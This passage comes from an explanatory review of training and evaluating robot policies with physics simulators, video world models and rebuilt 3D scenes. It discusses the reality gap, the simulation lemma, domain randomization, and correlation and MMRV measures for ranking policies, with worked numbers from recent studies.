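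3D World Simulator had the smallest errors, but all three older 3D models did worse than all three video models, so working in 3D was not enough to make a model accurate. Wang and colleagues say the older 3D models deteriorated over long runs, particularly when one object hid another.

### Policies trained on the simulator's data

The team then tested whether data from the simulator could replace real demonstrations on three tasks: assembling parts, folding cloth and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. For each task, it collected 100 demonstrations on a real two-armed robot and 100 in the simulator. It trained four kinds of imitation policy on each set and compared average success rates across the four.

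Wang and colleagues call the results "comparable". In the assembly task, policies trained on simulated images and touch readings also did much better than those trained on real images alone, so the predicted touch readings contained useful information. In the block-pushing task, the simulator supplied views from camera positions missing from the original recordings.

The word "comparable" could describe results that differ substantially. The main text doesn't give the number of real-robot trials behind each average. In a separate test of how well the simulator scores policies, the team ran each policy 20 times on the robot. If it did the same here, each average would rest on 80 trials. With success rates near 70%, chance alone could then produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points. The averages also don't show whether one kind of policy lost more than the others.

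More importantly, to build the simulator, the team had to record about 200 episodes, or two hours, of people operating the robot for each task. A developer would therefore need about 200 real episodes to build a simulator whose 100 demonstrations were about as useful as 100 real ones. This would save real robot time only if simulated demonstrations beyond the first 100 were also useful, or if developers could reuse the simulator for other purposes, such as new camera positions. The experiment tested new camera positions, but not whether 1,000 simulated demonstrations would beat 100 real ones.

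The experiment also used only imitation learning. Reinforcement learning would be harder for the simulator because it tries actions unlike those in the recordings. According to the Wang and colleagues project page, the cloth in the online demonstration "will look strange" if users move the arms to positions not covered by the training data.

The team trained a broader version of the model on Deform360, a dataset with more than 215 hours of recordings of 198 everyday objects. They then used it to plan movements for a real robot arm handling a cloth, a rope, a piece of foam and a toy sloth. Neither the arm nor these objects were in the dataset, which suggests that developers may not always need to build a new model for each task. But the team used the model only with a planner that chose actions during the task, and did not train a policy on data the model generated.

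The simulator covers only a fixed workspace around the robot's arms. Wang and colleagues fill in the rest with Gaussian splats of scanned rooms, and they can change these backgrounds without affecting the simulator's predictions. A splat from a generator such as Marble could presumably serve as the background too, while the learned model predicts how the objects move.

### The dispute over video and explicit 3D

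World Labs classes Genie 3 as a renderer, not a simulator. Yunzhu Li, who joined World Labs when it bought SceniX, said in a July 2026 interview that video models commonly make an object disappear when a robot pushes it forward, which gives the robot no useful feedback about what it should have done. TMTPost's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局*, a Chinese account of the interview, reports Li's view that a world for training robots must stay consistent over time, from every viewpoint and under every kind of interaction.

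A policy trained in such a model to clear a table could learn that pushing a cup makes it vanish. Google DeepMind acknowledges the underlying fault, saying that object permanence can drift in Genie 4.

The case for learned models is that hand-written physics also has serious weaknesses, including the heavy computation needed to simulate solids, cloth and fluids together. A learned model doesn't need separate hand-written rules for each. *Particle-Grid Neural Dynamics for Learning Deformable Object Models from RGB-D Videos* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns from depth-camera recordings how ropes, cloth and soft toys move. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a single network that simulates cloth, fluids and elastic solids. A learned model can also be trained on footage of a cluttered room without anyone modeling each object in it.

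Both of these systems, however, predict the motion of particles in 3D, and Yunzhu Li helped develop the first. They support the case for learning the rules of motion from data, but not for learning them from flat video. Li took a similar position in the interview, saying that a simulator need not rely purely on physics or purely on data, and could begin closer to conventional simulation and learn more as robots collected data.

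The best evidence that video models can serve as training environments is that agents have improved inside them. SIMA 2 got better at finding things in Genie 3's worlds, and Dreamer 4 got better at Minecraft. Both agents used a keyboard and mouse, and neither had to control how hard a gripper squeezed. An agent looking for a mushroom has to recognise it and reach it, so small errors in the mushroom's weight or position make little difference, but the same errors could make a robot drop it.

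Google uses both approaches. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon taught Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot to step on a bin's pedal and throw away a can. To practise, Argon built a jointed copy of the bin in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The post lists steering video world models as another way to use Argon for robot control.

To settle which approach trains robots better, researchers would need to train the same policy on the same task in a physics engine, a video model and an explicit 3D model, then test all three versions on a real robot. Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of video and 3D models, but they trained policies only on real data and on data from their own simulator.

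## Where simulation departs from reality and limits transfer

Every simulator gets some things wrong, whether programmers write its rules or a network learns them from recordings. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two quantities that are easy to confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap is the difference between one policy's results in the two:

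G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. ANYmal crossed mud and snow after training only on rigid ground. But a policy that scores well in simulation can also fail completely on the real robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy that survived 95% of one set of simulated runs when trained and tested without random variation. On the real bicycle, policies trained this way caused strong vibrations, and the robot fell immediately.

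### Appearance and geometry

A policy that acts on camera images can fail before the robot touches anything. *GS-Playground* (2026) presents a simulator that draws scenes as Gaussian splats. Its developers rebuilt their real workspace in the simulator and trained a robot arm there to pick up a cube. The arm then succeeded in 18 of 20 real attempts. They repeated the training with the same network, training settings and randomization in three other simulators, whose images looked much less like the real scene. Each of the three resulting policies failed all 20 of its real attempts.

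A robot doesn't always have to train in a copy of the place where it will work. MolmoBot did well in unfamiliar real rooms after training in a wide variety of simulated ones. That variety makes real images more likely to resemble something the policy has already learned to handle. The cube-picking policies trained with far less variety, so their one simulated scene had to look like the real one.

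*RoboRender* (2026) uses a video generator to repaint plain simulated recordings in a photographic style while preserving the shapes in them. Policies trained on the repainted recordings worked on real robots without further training, including on tasks that involved opening a drawer and a fridge.

Wrong positions in simulation can harm transfer more than wrong colours. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 real trials to test which kinds of variation in simulation help a two-armed robot (*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*). They trained the same type of VLA on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, and each training run varied different aspects of the simulation.

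| What varied in the simulated scenes | Average real success over the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Distracting objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Wall and table textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

A policy that always trains at one table height can learn to lower the gripper by a fixed distance. If the real table is 2 centimetres lower, the gripper closes above the object. Varying the height during training forces the policy to use the image to estimate the distance.

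Camera errors cause a similar problem. If a simulated camera's direction is off by 2 degrees, an object 1 metre away appears about 3.5 centimetres out of place. *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports this kind of error in simulated replays of real robot recordings. With the original dataset's camera calibration, the simulated gripper closed beside its target, and many correct grasps became wrong ones. With a better calibration, the simulated grasp matched the real one in 69.5% of the episodes that could be compared.

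### Contact, friction and soft materials

When a gripper touches an object, the result depends on forces that simulators calculate only roughly. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators often reduce contact to a few points and use simple friction rules to save computing time. Real surfaces deform under pressure and can switch between sticking and slipping.

Suppose a gripper holds a 0.5-kilogram object between two fingers. Each finger must press with a force of at least:

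F = mg / (2μ)

Here m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ is the friction coefficient, and the 2 accounts for the two fingers holding the object. If the object weighs 4.9 newtons and μ is 0.6 in the simulator, each finger must press with at least 4.1 newtons. A policy rewarded for gentle grips might settle on 5 newtons, a margin of about a fifth. If μ is really 0.4, each finger must press with at least 6.1 newtons. At 5 newtons, the fingers can support only 4 newtons of the object's weight, so the robot drops it.

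*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes how a legged robot can fall when developers set the simulated range of ground friction too high. The policy learns to rely on grip that the real floor doesn't provide, and the robot slips.

*High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) measured how wrong physics in simulation affects real-world manipulation. Its system uses a multimodal language model to estimate the physical properties of objects. Replacing these estimates with implausible default values reduced real-world success from 85% to 51% at wiping and from 69% to 54% at picking up and placing a soft object. Because the default values were badly wrong, the comparison doesn't show how accurate the estimates need to be.

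Soft materials are hard to simulate partly because they can take so many shapes. A rigid mug's position and orientation can be described with six numbers, while a crumpled towel may need thousands. Most robot simulators assume that bodies are rigid. Developers can simulate soft materials more accurately by fitting a simulator to recordings of the actual material. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that success rates in such a simulator closely matched real ones when robots packed a soft toy and routed a rope.

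### Motors, delays and people

Simulated motors usually deliver the requested torque immediately. Real ones lag, their gears have slack, and their manufacturers often build in filters that customers can't inspect. A weak battery also reduces the torque available. Even a short delay matters when a robot moves quickly, because a gripper travelling at half a metre per second moves 2 centimetres in 40 milliseconds.

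A robot trained with an inaccurate motor model can walk well but still waste energy. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) modelled the ANYmal robot's motors more accurately and rewarded its policy for reducing electrical and mechanical losses. The robot's cost of transport, the energy it uses per unit of weight and distance, was 32% lower than with earlier methods.

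People are harder to model than motors, and few studies have measured how much performance is lost in transfer as a result. Aljalbout and colleagues say that developers usually simulate people as simple agents that move in fixed patterns and react to the robot in basic ways. A policy may learn to exploit this behavior, for instance by relying on simulated people to always step aside.

A policy that ignores other agents can collide with them. The Swift racing drone's policy received no information about opponents, and the drone lost several races by colliding with them.

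### The simulation lemma

A mathematical result called the simulation lemma limits how much these errors can matter. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. If the simulator gives the correct rewards, then for any policy π:

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ γ·ε·R_max / (1 − γ)²

The reward per step ranges from 0 to R_max. The error ε is the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next, which is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong outcomes in the situation where it is least accurate. The denominator contains (1 − γ) twice because errors can build up over time, and each one can affect all later rewards.

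With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the highest possible return is 100. If ε is 0.001, the lemma allows the real and simulated returns to differ by up to 9.9. If ε is 0.01, meaning the simulator is at least 99% right at every step, they can differ by up to 99, which is almost the whole range, so the lemma provides practically no guarantee.

Part of the problem is the lemma itself, which lets errors add up until they exceed 100% of the probability. Lobel and Parr corrected this and found the smallest limit that always holds. For R_max = 1, it is:

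1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

This gives 9.0 for ε = 0.001 and 49.7 for ε = 0.01. The second figure is half of the possible return, and some simulators are that far off. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step that it holds a glass. In the simulator the glass never slips, so the return is 100. In reality the robot has a 1% chance at each step of dropping and breaking the glass, after which it earns nothing, so the return is about 50. The worst error for a simulator of a given accuracy is therefore to omit a failure from which the robot can't recover.

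The lemma compares the same policy in two worlds, but a policy trained to be the best in the simulator may not be the best in reality. Lobel and Parr show that it can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice the lemma's limit.

### Why practice often does better

The lemma assumes that the simulator's largest error could occur anywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages the error over the situations the policy encounters. A badly modelled oven in a simulated kitchen, for example, may never affect a robot that only opens drawers.

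Some simulator errors have no effect on the reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static gets almost every pixel of the screen wrong, but it can still predict the robot's success perfectly.

The lemma's error measure can also assign a physics engine a large error for a tiny difference. Suppose an engine predicts that a mug will stop at one exact point, and the real mug always stops 0.1 millimetres away. The predicted and real outcomes never match, so ε is 1, its maximum, even though the difference hardly matters to a gripper. Dann and colleagues suggest that measures that account for the distance between outcomes are often better suited to such cases.

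A policy can correct small errors as it goes. If a foot lands 2 centimetres too low, the robot's sensors detect this and the next action can compensate, but no later action can compensate for a dropped glass.

A policy that learns by trial and error may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Dann and colleagues point out that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial step that the policy learns to repeat. They propose training the simulator against a second policy that searches for such steps. In small control experiments, this reduced errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that mattered most.

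### The cost of too much randomization

Using domain randomization to handle the uncertain friction in the grasping example may produce a grip that crushes fragile objects. If the simulated range goes down to μ = 0.3, a policy that must never drop the object has to press with 8.2 newtons, a third more than the real object needs. If the object breaks at 7 newtons, no single grip force works across the whole range, although 6.5 newtons would work for the real object.

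A policy that can sense slipping can start at 5 newtons and tighten its grip if the object moves. Without slip sensing, a policy has to use one force for every object that looks the same.

Walking robots show a similar trade-off. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of randomization ranges by how closely a humanoid followed a commanded forward speed. The typical error was 0.345 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.265 with wide ranges and 0.201 with ranges the developers tuned. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

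*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that, across several learning algorithms, a little randomization often improved transfer between different simulated environments, but adding more could reduce the gain.

Training on a wide range of simulator settings may still leave a policy unprepared for the real robot. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a range containing the true value helps little if training almost never samples values near it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of settings can also teach a policy the wrong lessons, and recommends measuring the robot first when a task demands precision.

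### Repairs and the real data they need

Of the methods for fitting a simulator to measurements of a real robot, the one by Bjelonic and colleagues needs the least data. They hang the robot in the air and record it swinging all its joints for 20 to 60 seconds, at gradually rising speeds. A program then fits the simulator to the recording, testing 4,096 sets of parameters at a time. Each set contains the friction, damping, inertia and position offset of every joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 numbers for a robot with 12 joints.

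The team then trained walking policies without randomizing these properties, but still varied the ground's friction and pushed the simulated robots. The policies worked on three main robots and ten others. But because the legs never touch anything during the recording, the method provides no data on contact.

**Learning a correction.** Some errors don't correspond to any setting in the simulator. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, trained a network to correct for them. They first ran a policy on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and recorded its movements with motion-capture cameras. They then replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, where the robot drifted away from the recording, and the network learned how to change each command so that the two matched. The corrected simulator predicts the next state s′ as:

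s′ = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a))

Here f_sim is the original simulator, s is the robot's state, a is the policy's command and Δ is the learned correction. If the simulated motors are too strong, Δ weakens the commands to the legs, so the simulated robot fails to jump, like the real one. The team trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, then ran it on the real robot without Δ.

Gao and colleagues first tested the idea with a second simulator in place of reality. After one second of replayed commands, the robot's body was on average 81 millimetres out of place. Adjusting its mass, balance and motor settings reduced this to 78 millimetres, while the learned correction reduced it to 38. On the real robot, further training with the correction lowered the average position error for a kick from 61 to 50 millimetres. For a movement that the correction had not been trained on, the error fell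 from 159 to 112 millimetres.

Correcting the simulator for all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded movements, but the fast motions overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team therefore used 100 recordings to correct only the four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage made the simulator least accurate.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes RialTo, which scans a real scene to make a simulated copy with moving parts. It adds a few real demonstrations, then improves the policy by reinforcement learning in the copy. Across eight manipulation tasks, robustness was over 67 percentage points higher than with an imitation baseline. Each new scene requires a new scan and new demonstrations, so the method suits a robot that will stay in one place.

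SplatSim, another method in He and Xu's survey, rebuilds only the appearance of the scene. Policies trained in its splat scenes succeeded in 86.25% of real-world attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. Realistic images therefore closed much, but not all, of the gap between simulation and reality.

Training briefly on the real robot can improve a policy learned in simulation. RCAN converts varied images into one plain, simulated style, so that the policy always receives similar images. He and Xu report that a policy using RCAN grasped 70% of real objects without real practice and 91% after 5,000 real grasps, which was comparable to a system trained on 580,000 real grasps. At 30 seconds per grasp, 5,000 would take one robot about 42 hours, while 580,000 would take almost seven months.

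Developers can also mix real and simulated data from the start. *Physical AI* cites a study in which adding simulated data to real data improved real-world performance by 38% on average. In a study of pushing tasks, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too. In that study, mixing the two also worked better than training first in simulation and then on real data. Even a few real recordings may therefore be more useful if developers include them from the start than if they save them for later.

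### Rodney Brooks's objection about touch

None of these repairs gives the robot a sense of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that robots can't learn to use their hands well without touch. Brooks has built robots for decades and now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so the argument also suits the company's commercial interests.

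Brooks says that machine learning's successes in speech, images and text all depended on engineers first putting the data into a suitable form. They split sound into frequency bands, arranged pixels in a grid and divided text into common fragments. These methods drew on long experience of recording speech, pictures and writing for other people. Touch has no comparable tradition, because people have never developed a general way to record and replay a sensation.

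Touch also carries a lot of information. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a test in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies training humanoids on videos of human hands are collecting the wrong data, because the videos don't show how hard the fingers press.

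This is a strong argument against learning from video alone, but it applies less directly to simulation. A physics engine calculates the forces at every contact, so a developer can include them in the policy's observations. InsertAnything did this with fingertip forces, and its policy transferred well to real insertions.

Optical touch sensors can record some kinds of touch, using a camera that films a soft pad from the inside as it deforms against an object. He and Xu point out that these sensors produce images, so developers can apply the methods they already use for vision. A program called TACTO can simulate these images fast enough for training. The images give touch something like the pixel grid that Brooks says it lacks, but the camera may miss the faint, rapid vibrations that warn a person that an object is slipping.

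The match test can also be interpreted in more than one way, because the woman eventually lit the match using her sight and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. Robots can compensate in similar ways. The policy in *Blind Precise Assembly* had no touch sensor, but it usually succeeded by using the positions of its joints and gripper, which change when the peg meets resistance.

Still, He and Xu agree with Brooks that touch is hard to simulate accurately. Contact forces change quickly and depend on tiny surface details that standard robot files don't record. He and Xu expect randomization to transfer touch less reliably than vision, but they found no controlled study that tests this. The successful insertions suggest that simple force readings can transfer, but they don't show that a robot could learn to pick a match out of a box.

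### The tasks that lose most

The loss in performance was uneven in Jin and colleagues' real trials. The table gives the results for policies trained with all five kinds of variation, tested in unfamiliar simulated scenes and on the real robot.

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Share of simulated success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking two bowls | 65% | 63.1% | 97% |
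| Placing an empty cup | 44% | 41.0% | 93% |
| Pressing a bell | 54% | 49.7% | 92% |
| Picking up two bottles | 52% | 23.8% | 46% |
| Hitting a block with a hammer | 49% | 11.5% | 23% |

The hammer task looked slightly easier than placing a cup in simulation, but on the real robot the policy succeeded at it little more than a quarter as often. Even after further training with reinforcement learning in varied simulated scenes, the policy succeeded with the hammer in 72% of simulated attempts but only 16.2% of real ones.

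Jin and colleagues don't identify the cause. A likely cause is that a hammer can twist in the gripper when it is lifted off-centre or strikes the block, and how much it twists depends on friction and on exactly where the fingers hold the handle. A bowl that shifts slightly during a lift can still land inside another bowl.

In the same study, more realistic images improved real-world success more than realistic physics did, though the benefit became marginal beyond a medium setting. However, the policies tested copied demonstrations and took their input from a single camera, so recognising and locating objects was a large part of the problem. In the wiping experiment, where the robot had to maintain contact, implausible physics reduced success by 34 percentage points.

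Better images improve what the policy observes, but not how the simulator computes the effects of its actions. A dry bottle and a slightly greasy one may look identical yet need different grips. If the simulator gives both the same friction, better lighting and textures won't teach the policy to hold the greasy one. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, a robotics newsletter, calls a scene made with World Labs' splat generator "a weightless world". *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulated experience is useful only if it preserves the physical consequences of actions.

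Performance therefore probably drops most in tasks where success depends on forces that a camera can't show and mistakes are hard to undo. These include using tools, wiping, handling soft objects and gripping fragile ones. Peg insertion is also such a task, but policies trained with accurate part shapes and no realistic images transferred well.

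## Generated worlds as tests of robot policies

A simulator that is too inaccurate to train a robot may still be accurate enough to compare policies trained elsewhere. Developers often have several candidate policies, or many saved versions of one, and need to know which will work best on the real robot. If a simulator ranks them correctly, developers can pick the best one even when every simulated score is much too low.

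Suppose three policies would open a drawer in 80%, 60% and 50% of real attempts. A developer who picked one at random would get 63% on average, while one who used a reliable test to pick the best would get 80%. For the earlier fleet that opens a million drawers at 5 cents each, the test would be worth about $8,300, even without being used to train any of the policies.

Comparing policies also works with a less accurate simulator than training them does. If the simulator's error, b(π), is about the same for every policy, it doesn't change their ranking, and a policy that has never trained in the simulator has had no chance to learn to exploit its faults.

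### Correlation and rank violation

Researchers usually report two measures of how well simulated scores match real ones. The first, Pearson correlation, measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line:

r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)²]

Here x_i is the real score of policy i, y_i is its simulated score, and the bars mark averages over all policies. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and an r near 0 means no linear relationship. If a simulator halved the three drawer scores to 40%, 30% and 25%, r would still be 1.

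Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, pointed out two weaknesses of this measure. It penalises a simulator whose scores follow a curve, even if the order is perfect. And when policies are about equally good, small random differences between them can change r a great deal. Ordinary rank correlation avoids the first problem but treats every swap alike, whether the two policies are nearly equal or far apart. Li and colleagues therefore proposed mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

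MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |x_i − x_j| · w_ij

N is the number of policies, and w_ij is 1 if simulation puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real-world performance among its wrongly ordered pairs, then averages these gaps over all policies, so a perfect ranking gives 0.

Suppose three policies have real scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, and simulated scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.35. Simulation reverses the order of the second and third policies, whose real scores differ by 0.10. The largest violation is 0 for the first policy and 0.10 for each of the others, so MMRV is 0.20/3, or about 0.067. The correlation is 0.84. If simulation had reversed the order of the first and second policies instead, MMRV would have been twice as high, because their real scores differ by 0.20.

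Neither measure is an estimate of how often a policy will succeed in reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) shows that a few real trials can correct the simulated score. One policy averaged 0.174 over 700 simulated runs. In 60 matched pairs of runs, it averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation. Adding the difference of 0.058 to 0.174 gives a corrected score of 0.232. Its standard error is a little over 3 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the 60 real runs alone.

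The gain in precision depends on whether the policy succeeds and fails in the same individual runs in simulation as in reality. In another experiment, a policy succeeded in 98% of real runs, which left almost no variation to predict, and the correlation between matched simulated and real runs was close to zero. For that policy, the corrected score would have been less precise than a score from the real runs alone.

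### Early tests in Habitat and SIMPLER

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles for *Sim2Real Predictivity*, an early study of navigation. They ran nine policies both in the room and in a copy of it inside the Habitat simulator. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost every policy did extremely well in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. One cause was Habitat's handling of collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when it touched something.

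Turning off sliding raised the correlation to 0.844. Under SPL, which also penalises detours, the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. The team chose this setting using the same nine policies, so the correlation for new policies might be lower. Habitat still allowed sliding by default in 2025, and *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) found that the agents for one published method, FGPrompt, were trained and tested with sliding on.

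Li and colleagues applied the same approach to robot arms in SIMPLER, the benchmark whose hand-made scenes Choi and colleagues later compared with generated ones. To make the simulation more realistic, they fitted the simulated arm's controller to real recordings and placed photographs of the real workspace behind the simulated objects. Across about 1,500 episodes, they found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance for the policies of the time.

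That result has not held up well for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five recent VLAs and up to nine tabletop tasks.

| Simulator | Average correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.030 |

These averages cover tests that changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects, although SIMPLER had no test with new objects. VLA-Arena's correlation, for example, was 0.99 when the wording changed but 0.24 when the appearance changed, so a simulator that tests one weakness well can test another poorly. The real scores are also uncertain, because each policy had only five real attempts at each task under each type of change.

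### SimFoundry's rebuilt scenes

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that developers can use generated scenes to test robot policies. It describes a system, built by NVIDIA and four universities, that turns one video of a real tabletop into a simulation. Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, co-wrote the paper.

The system picks a frame from the video and estimates its depth. A vision-language model lists the objects, and a second model cuts one object out. An image editor fills the gap, and the process repeats until the table is empty. An image-to-3D generator makes a mesh from each cut-out, and another program places it where the object stood. For a drawer or lid, a vision-language model writes code for the joint, and a second one checks a video of the simulated movement and returns errors for the first to correct. As in EmbodiedGen V2,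 the CoACD algorithm makes the collision shapes and a vision-language model estimates mass and friction.

This takes about five minutes per object. A person then spent a few minutes adjusting the scenes for the robot experiments, so the results below don't measure the fully automatic version. The system also assumes that everything rests on one flat surface.

Ranawaka and colleagues tested five policies: π0, its successor π0.5, two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, and DreamZero, which combines a world model with a policy. The first three tasks in the table were harder, so the team trained three of the policies further on 50 real demonstrations per task. For the other four tasks, it ran all five policies without further training. Each policy had 25 attempts per task. The table lists success rates in percent, with real rates first and simulated rates second.

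| | Stack dishes | Store a marker in a drawer | Throw away trash | Serve fruit | Put a cup in a bowl | Put a marker in a cup | Clear a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100 / 34 | 48 / 4 | 20 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 88 / 56 | 40 / 40 | 0 / 12 |
| π0.5 | 100 / 64 | 60 / 20 | 48 / 4 | 72 / 80 | 100 / 92 | 92 / 88 | 40 / 36 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40 / 0 | 32 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 20 | 68 / 40 | 28 / 28 | 0 / 0 |
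| GR00T N1.7 | – | – | – | 40 / 32 | 92 / 92 | 88 / 88 | 8 / 28 |
| DreamZero | – | – | – | 8 / 12 | 100 / 92 | 88 / 80 | 16 / 28 |
| Correlation (r) | 0.883 | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.907 | 0.995 | 0.810 |
| MMRV | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

The average correlation over the seven tasks is 0.911, and the average MMRV is 0.018. On the four easier tasks, the simulated scores differed from the real ones by about 9 percentage points on average. On the three harder tasks, they differed by about 36 points and were almost always too low, yet the average correlation was nearly the same for both groups. Ranawaka and colleagues say that small errors in a rebuilt scene can put policies trained on real demonstrations into situations they haven't learned to handle.

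The trash task's correlation of 0.910 is fragile because it depends on one simulated success, by π0.5, in 75 attempts. The correlation would have been about −0.10 if π0 had scored that success instead, and undefined if all 75 attempts had failed.

Starting a simulated task partway through can make a low score more informative. When the team began the marker task with the drawer already open, π0.5's simulated success rate rose from 20% to 76%, so opening the drawer was the main difficulty. On the three harder tasks, using scores from partial starts raised the average correlation with real full-task scores from 0.90 to 0.95.

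The team also rebuilt its scenes with *PolaRiS* (2025), an earlier method that combines a Gaussian splat of the background with hand-placed objects. PolaRiS averaged a correlation of about 0.31, excluding the trash task, which every policy failed in simulation. *PolaRiS* had reported strong correlations in unfamiliar scenes. The method works best when policies first train briefly on its simulated data, but Ranawaka and colleagues skipped this training to test existing policies unchanged. Their comparison therefore shows that SimFoundry is much better without this training, but not which method is better when developers use PolaRiS as intended.

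### What varied scenes added to training

SimFoundry can also create training data by changing a rebuilt scene. It can swap one pot for another, rearrange the table or propose a related task. Ranawaka and colleagues report average gains of 17, 21 and 40 percentage points from varying objects, layouts and tasks, respectively. The paper's detailed tables show that the layout and task gains come from simulation, although its summary describes all three as real-world results.

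| What the team varied | Reported gain | Where the team measured it | Average success without variation | Average success with variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 17 points | Real robots | 29% | 44% |
| Layouts | 21 points | Simulation | 23% | 44% |
| Tasks | 40 points | Simulation | 36% | 76% |

The averages in the last two columns are calculated from the individual results. They match the reported gains for layouts and tasks, but the real-robot results for objects give a gain of 15 points rather than the reported 17. The largest real-robot gain was in lifting unfamiliar pots onto a stove with two arms, where success rose from 14% to 64%.

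A separate experiment used a real robot to test whether training on many tasks improves performance on new ones. The team trained π0.5 on 13 tasks that the system had proposed for one cluttered table. The robot's success rate on those tasks rose from 28% to about 45%. On seven tasks left out of training, the rate was 26% before and 26% to 29% afterwards, depending on which version of π0.5 the team started from.

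### Video models and companies' own figures

A learned video model can also test robot policies without anyone rebuilding the scene as separate objects. Runway, which sells video generators, gave its robotics model starting images from RoboArena, a benchmark of real robot trials. Eight policies then acted in the generated video. People rated the robot's progress in 1,450 runs, with about ten ratings per run. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.033 for Runway's model.

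Chen and colleagues interpret this MMRV as a negligible worst-case error. But MMRV is an average over policies, so with eight policies, a value of 0.033 could mean that two policies whose real scores differ by as much as 0.13 were ranked in the wrong order. The researchers acknowledge that they tested rankings rather than absolute success rates, and only on tabletop tasks with one type of arm.

*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.989, for another learned simulator and eight RoboArena policies. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the runs, and the whole evaluation took 100 hours of NVIDIA H100 time. The correlation improved as the number of trials increased. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations on four tasks, but its developers chose starting positions from the simulator's training distribution, where its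 predictions should be most reliable.

The robotics company Genesis AI combines a physics engine with a photorealistic renderer in its Genesis World 1.0 platform. According to Robotics and Automation News, the company says that 40,000 attempts at handling objects would take a real robot 166 hours but take the simulator 30 minutes on a cluster of graphics processors. The real robot would have only about 15 seconds per attempt, including any time needed to put the objects back, so the true saving could be larger. The company also reports that simulated and real performance "correlate" at about 89%, but the article doesn't give the number of policies or explain how the figure was calculated.

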